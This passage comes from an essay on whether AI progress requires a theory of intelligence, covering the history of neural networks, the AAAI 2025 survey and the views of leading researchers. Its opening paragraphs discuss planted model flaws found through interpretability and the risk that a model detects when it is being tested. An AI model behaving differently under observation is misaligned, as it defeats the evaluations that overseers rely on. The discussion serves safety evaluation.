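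Dario Amodei shares some of this worry but expects interpretability to help. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares the goal to a brain scan for AI and says Anthropic wants to be able to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Such exercises help show what a scan would miss, which people need to know before a clean result can reassure them. However, they only test how well researchers find the kinds of flaws that someone thought to plant.

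Other people would rely mostly on testing. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes epistemic rigour, which produces scientific understanding, from operational rigour, which produces reliable performance, and argues that deep learning has advanced mainly through the second. Testing can establish reliability without an explanation, as it did for aspirin, but it takes a lot of tests to rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious failure is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a billion uses, that would still allow about 300,000 serious failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the uses, which may not be true if the model can detect when it is being tested.

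A *safety case* can combine incomplete kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each step has its own evidence, so a critic can see which step is weakest. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for AI. An oil company can show that its fire walls will hold for two hours without a complete theory of combustion, and an AI company might similarly show that a model is safe without a theory of deep learning.

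How much understanding a safety case requires depends on its argument. A company might show that a model lacks the skills to help make a biological weapon, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. Tests and ordinary computer security could support either claim, even if nobody understood the model's weights at all. But these claims become harder to defend as models gain skills and companies give them more access. The company would then have to argue that the model could do serious harm but won't, which is a claim about the model's goals.

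Learning mechanics, as Simon and colleagues describe it, would not be enough to support that claim. They hope it will give AI safety a firmer basis and help regulators describe what they are regulating. But they expect the theory to predict averages, and a model whose average loss was very close to the prediction could still do something disastrous once in a million conversations. Evidence about that model's goals would have to come from examining its internals through interpretability, or from tests in which it had a real opportunity to misbehave and could not detect that it was being observed.

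## Who holds which view, and how views have moved

AI researchers have twice lost interest in neural networks and later returned to them. Mathematical objections contributed to the neglect both times, which helps explain why LeCun reacted so strongly in 2017 when Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy.

### The perceptron

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron, an early neural network. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI, describes a hardware version with 400 light sensors and electric motors that adjusted the weights. The New York Times reported that the finished machine should be able to "perceive, recognize and identify its surroundings without human training or control".

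In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines cannot do. The best-known example is *exclusive or*, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron with a single layer of weights outputs 1 if *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* is above a threshold, *t*, and 0 otherwise. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

- inputs of 0 and 0 must give 0, so *t* ≥ 0
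- inputs of 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*
- inputs of 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*
- inputs of 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

The two middle conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is above 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also above *t*, which contradicts the last condition. A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. But nobody had a good way to train the extra layer.

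Many people later remembered *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks had no future. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this "official history" arose because symbolic AI researchers were establishing their field and needed to justify their methods and funding. The book's proofs could instead have encouraged researchers to study networks with more layers. Olazaran adds that people rewrote this history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

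Cardon and colleagues report that a small circle at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that the US Air Force and the defence research agency ARPA gave to AI research between 1964 and 1974, which fits this account. But the technical problem the symbolic researchers pointed to was real. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a part of a technology that lags behind and holds up the rest. Funding and status can explain why people treated a limit on single-layer networks as if it applied to all neural networks, but this would have been harder to do if anyone had had a working multilayer network.

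### Guarantees and the second neglect

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that gradient descent could train networks with several layers. This led to a short-lived revival, which included LeCun's work on reading postal codes. According to Cardon and colleagues, institutions rarely supported neural networks between 1995 and 2007, and conferences rejected papers about them. Many researchers preferred *support vector machines* (SVMs), which classify a new example by comparing it with a few selected training examples.

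Support vector machines (SVMs) worked very well on small datasets, and their training had a mathematical guarantee. Their loss is *convex*, meaning that the loss halfway between any two settings is never higher than the average of the losses at those settings. A program that keeps going downhill on such a loss therefore cannot get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest.

Even a tiny neural network can lack this property. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*, and should learn to output the input unchanged. With an input of 1, its squared error is (*ab* − 1)². The error is 0 when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1. Halfway between these points, both weights are 0 and the error is 1. The slope there is zero in every direction, so gradient descent starting exactly there would not move.

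One of the pioneers of deep learning in France told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers kept rejecting papers with the words "they're not convex!" This was true, but it mattered less than the reviewers thought. In the tiny network, the two solutions are equally good, and gradient descent with small steps reaches one of them from almost any random start. Large networks have a huge number of such symmetries, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the output. The guarantee for SVMs also covered only finding the best settings for the training problem, not whether the designers had chosen a good way of comparing photographs.

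In 2007 the NIPS conference turned down papers by Hinton, LeCun and their allies, so they held their own meeting in Vancouver. LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" and complained of an epidemic of "convexitis". He later said that when experiments suggest something the theory can't guarantee, "that precisely means that the theory is maladapted". LeCun (2010) wrote in summer school slides that the machine learning community "oscillates between defeatism and denial".

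The critics of neural networks had a better case than later events suggest. A computer vision researcher recalled that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work, and that LeCun's latest one, with ten layers, seemed no better than its predecessors. LeCun replied that there wasn't enough data. Nobody could yet tell whether he was right, and he was vindicated only after the data had grown from the 9,298 postal digits of his early work to the 14 million pictures in ImageNet. In 2009 researchers also found that graphics chips could train a network up to 70 times faster.

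### The rejected paper and the 2012 contest

Even in 2012, most computer vision specialists designed their systems largely by hand. In a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore "provided no insight into how to design a vision ...".

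LeCun withdrew the paper after seeing the reviews. In a letter that circulated online, he complained that the reviewers had faulted the system for learning all its features. A machine learning conference published the paper later that year. On his website, LeCun reports complaints that selective conferences with double-blind reviewing stifle innovation, and proposes an alternative. In 2013 he and Yoshua Bengio founded a conference with open reviews.

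The prologue gives the winning side's account of the dispute. The reviewers' reason makes some sense if the purpose of a conference is to explain vision, because a system can recognise objects well without helping anyone understand how it does so. But the prologue also says that most vision researchers assumed the task could never be solved just by showing a network labelled pictures, an engineering prediction that soon proved wrong.

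In October 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the annual ImageNet contest. Their network had 60 million weights and trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. It left the right label out of its top five guesses for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A researcher who described the announcement to Cardon and colleagues said that ten years of sophistication had gone "out the window". When someone asked Krizhevsky whether his models still worked if the image moved, he apparently didn't understand the question, and LeCun stood up to answer it.

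Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015) calls it misleading to claim that the field had ignored neural networks until then. He points out that convolutional networks had won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011, performing twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest rival system. His own group built those networks, so he has a stake in the history too.

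The vision researchers changed their minds quickly. One sceptic had told Hinton beforehand that only results on the field's own datasets would convince them. After the contest, the researchers asked whether other groups could reproduce the result and whether the method could also locate objects in a picture. Within a year or two the answer to both questions was yes. Both camps had accepted the test in advance, so the sceptics could hardly dismiss the result. Pessimists and optimists about human-level AI share no such test, so surveys of their opinions are harder to interpret.

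### What 475 researchers said about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by 24 experienced researchers, including Rodney Brooks. The report included a survey of 475 people, in which 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to be "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AAAI, 2025).

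Press reports narrowed the claim. The Decoder presented the result as scepticism about language models, and TechSpot as doubt about adding computing power and data to current models. The phrase "current AI approaches" could also include reinforcement learning, searching for answers and calling other programs. A respondent who expected language models to fail but reinforcement learning to succeed might therefore have answered "likely".

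About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may describe only the people who chose to answer about general intelligence.

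Work on the report ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so the survey came before the machine-checked proofs and the large gains on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Some respondents may have changed their minds since then, though others could fairly say that the systems behind these results relied on more than scaling.

### Doubting scale without demanding a theory

If scaling were enough to reach human-level AI, nobody would need to explain intelligence first, so anyone who thinks such an explanation is necessary should doubt that scaling is enough. But someone can doubt scaling without thinking an explanation is necessary, because researchers can try other methods without one.

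A respondent could have answered "unlikely" for several reasons:

- someone must find a missing method, but could find it by trial and error
- someone must have a new idea about learning or memory, but need not explain intelligence as a whole
- nobody will succeed without a scientific explanation of intelligence
- artificial general intelligence is impossible or too vague to aim at

The survey result does not distinguish between these views, and only the third requires a theory of intelligence. Another finding suggests that many respondents had missing methods in mind. Of those who answered the question about reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Engineers can add a symbolic program to a neural network without explaining intelligence.

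Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a member of the panel, did connect the two issues. TechSpot quotes him criticising the vast investments in scaling because no comparable effort went into understanding the results. Even so, his complaint is about priorities, since a company could spend too little on understanding its systems and still build human-level AI. Russell's work on AI safety gives him good reason to worry about that outcome.

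### LeCun and Sutton

LeCun has not changed sides, although he now says that large language models (LLMs) will not reach human-level intelligence. In March 2025 he said at an Nvidia conference that he was "not so interested in LLMs anymore". Later that year he left Meta to start a company that develops world models.

One of his arguments is that a language model's mistakes accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is:

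(1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of making an error on each token, its chance of making no errors is 37% over 1,000 tokens and under 1% over 5,000. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that the model never recovers from an error. People can notice and correct a slip in a long calculation, and newer models can too, especially when a program such as Lean checks their work. The 166-page proof about fluids would have been practically impossible if every mistake had been permanent.

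LeCun's alternative, described in a 2022 paper, is a network that learns to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next. It doesn't predict every pixel of a video, because details such as the movement of individual leaves are unpredictable and usually unimportant. This is still deep learning, and LeCun has no complete theory of intelligence to prove that it will work, so he remains an optimist in Cremer's sense. His view also fits what he said in 2017. He thinks engineers should invent the next method before anyone can fully explain it, instead of continuing to enlarge language models.

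Richard Sutton's criticism of language models is compatible with his bitter lesson. In September 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they mimic people and are "not about figuring out what to do". He thinks an intelligent system needs a goal and must learn from the consequences of its actions. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, in line with the bitter lesson. But they also depend on human knowledge in the form of text, so Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually.

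The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that text could give a machine a head start before it learned from experience. Both men could appeal to the history of Go. AlphaGo studied human games before playing against itself, and it beat the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaZero, skipped the human games and became stronger still. But Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and a machine that started from nothing in a hospital or an office might take far too long to become useful.

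Sutton also said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He meant that goals and learning from experience matter more than language. He was not joining the pessimists in demanding an explanation of intelligence.

### Sutskever and Hassabis

Ilya Sutskever's views have moved further. He helped win the ImageNet contest and became chief scientist of OpenAI, which he left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. In 2023 he argued that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. In November 2025 he called the years until 2020 an age of research and the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

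Ilya Sutskever thinks that current models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

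GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 counts somewhat against him but doesn't refute him, since Astra may have practised similar games in training.

Sutskever says he chooses ideas by their simplicity and beauty and by asking what the brain really does. This sense of what is promising helps a researcher persist when early experiments fail, but it doesn't explain intelligence. A return to research therefore doesn't imply a return to theory, because a researcher with very good taste could find the missing method and still not know why it worked.

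Demis Hassabis started closer to the pessimists. He took a doctorate in neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind in 2010 with the aim of "solving" intelligence, and in 2017 he and three colleagues argued that a better understanding of biological brains could help people build intelligent machines. At an Axios event in December 2025 he said that companies must push the scaling of current systems as far as possible. He thought scaling would be at least a key component of artificial general intelligence and "could be the entirety", but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs comparable to the transformer would be necessary.

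Hassabis wants more than scaling, but the kind of breakthrough he describes could come from practical research like the work behind the transformer, whose inventors had no theory of intelligence. Sutskever has become less confident in scaling and Hassabis more willing to rely on it, so their views are now fairly similar.

### Marcus

Gary Marcus has changed his position least. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he listed ten concerns and concluded that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence. He has long recommended hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI. He also thinks children are born with some basic knowledge, including of objects and space, and that engineers should imitate this. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he called it "overdue, overhyped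 and underwhelming".

In the four years after Marcus's 2022 headline about deep learning hitting a wall, language models improved much more than the headline suggested. But Marcus can claim some success for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems. In July 2025 he argued that models that write and run code had accidentally vindicated him, because code is symbolic. The use of Lean to check mathematical proofs supports the same claim.

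An optimist can reply that the neural network writes the code and decides when to run it, so deep learning has learned to use symbols as a person learns to use a calculator. Under either description, engineers connected neural networks to symbolic programs without first explaining how people reason. Marcus was partly right that an ingredient was missing, but this gives little support to the view that a theory had to come first.

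### Training in different disciplines

People might disagree because they trained in different fields. Psychologists and neuroscientists spend their careers trying to explain minds, so they may notice what a machine lacks, while engineers may be satisfied when it works.

The best evidence on who holds which view is a citation map by Cardon and colleagues, who took 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence and linked authors cited in the same publications. The 100 most cited authors fell into two groups, one around neural networks and other machine learning, and one around symbolic AI. Researchers in the two groups evidently had different literatures, but the map doesn't show whether people believe in a method because they read about it or read about it because they already believe in it. It also divides authors by method, not by whether they want a theory.

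Discipline doesn't explain individual researchers' views very well. Hinton and Sutton both took their first degrees in psychology, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist, yet Hinton and Marcus have been opponents for years. LeCun is a computer scientist, but so were most of the reviewers who rejected neural networks in 2012. Discipline may still have an average effect that can't be seen from a few famous people. Cremer interviewed people from several fields, but too few in each to measure that effect.

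### Money and careers

Another possible explanation is that companies selling large models benefit if investors and governments believe that scaling will work. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of the technology industry, argues that the US government under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump has acted as "chief enabler" of American firms in the race to artificial general intelligence. If so, companies have a strong motive to promise that they can build it, though their executives may also believe the promise.

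Academics have incentives too, because a professor who can't afford a large training run has reason to hope that ideas matter more than scale. AAAI observes that researchers can get the necessary hardware more easily in companies, and that this raises questions about the role of academic research.

The survey's overall figure can't test this explanation. If all 475 people answered, about 90 were corporate researchers, about 385 were not, and 361 doubted scaling. Those 361 could have included all of the corporate researchers or none of them. Comparing the two groups' answers would be an easy first test.

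Even a large difference between them would be hard to interpret, because people who believe in scaling are more likely to join a company that does it. LeCun criticised language models while working for Meta, which was spending billions of dollars on them, so his employer's interests didn't determine his view. He and Sutskever now lead companies that would benefit if new ideas mattered more than scale, but they may have started those companies because they already believed that. To find out whether an employer changes researchers' opinions, someone would have to record those opinions before and after they changed jobs.

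The history of funding is firmer evidence, but of what researchers worked on rather than what they believed. When most of the money went to symbolic AI, fewer people worked on neural networks. Funding can therefore determine which methods improve, and researchers who later compare the results may mistake the effects of years of unequal funding for a difference in the quality of the ideas.

### Different meanings of intelligence

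Some of the disagreement is about words. The 2016 survey's forecast was 45 years for machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 122 years for them to do so in every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions are nearly equivalent, but the wording moved the forecast by 77 years.

AAAI's respondents also disagreed about what counts as reasoning. They could mark several properties as necessary:

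| Property of reasoning | Share who considered it necessary |
|---|---|
| It can incorporate knowledge | 77.5% |
| It can provide explanations | 72.5% |
| It takes several steps | 56.9% |
| It guarantees correct results | 37.4% |
| It uses a formal system and solver | 23.7% |

Two people who had seen the same answers would disagree about whether language models reason if one counted several steps as reasoning and the other required a guarantee.

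In December 2025, LeCun said publicly that there was no such thing as general intelligence because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains can in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

LeCun answered that the connections in a brain can't store nearly enough information to represent more than a minute fraction of the possible ways of assigning a yes or no to each signal from the optic nerve. Three nerve fibres that are each on or off can carry 2³, or 8, possible signals, which allow 2⁸, or 256, assignments. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the number of possible assignments is 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000. He is right, but Hassabis had never claimed that a brain could learn all of them in practice. LeCun said that the disagreement was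 largely about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

Even with a shared vocabulary, Hassabis and LeCun would still disagree about what AI systems will be able to do. Both want machines that can do what people do, but Hassabis thinks scaled-up versions of current systems might be enough, while LeCun is confident that language models will not be.
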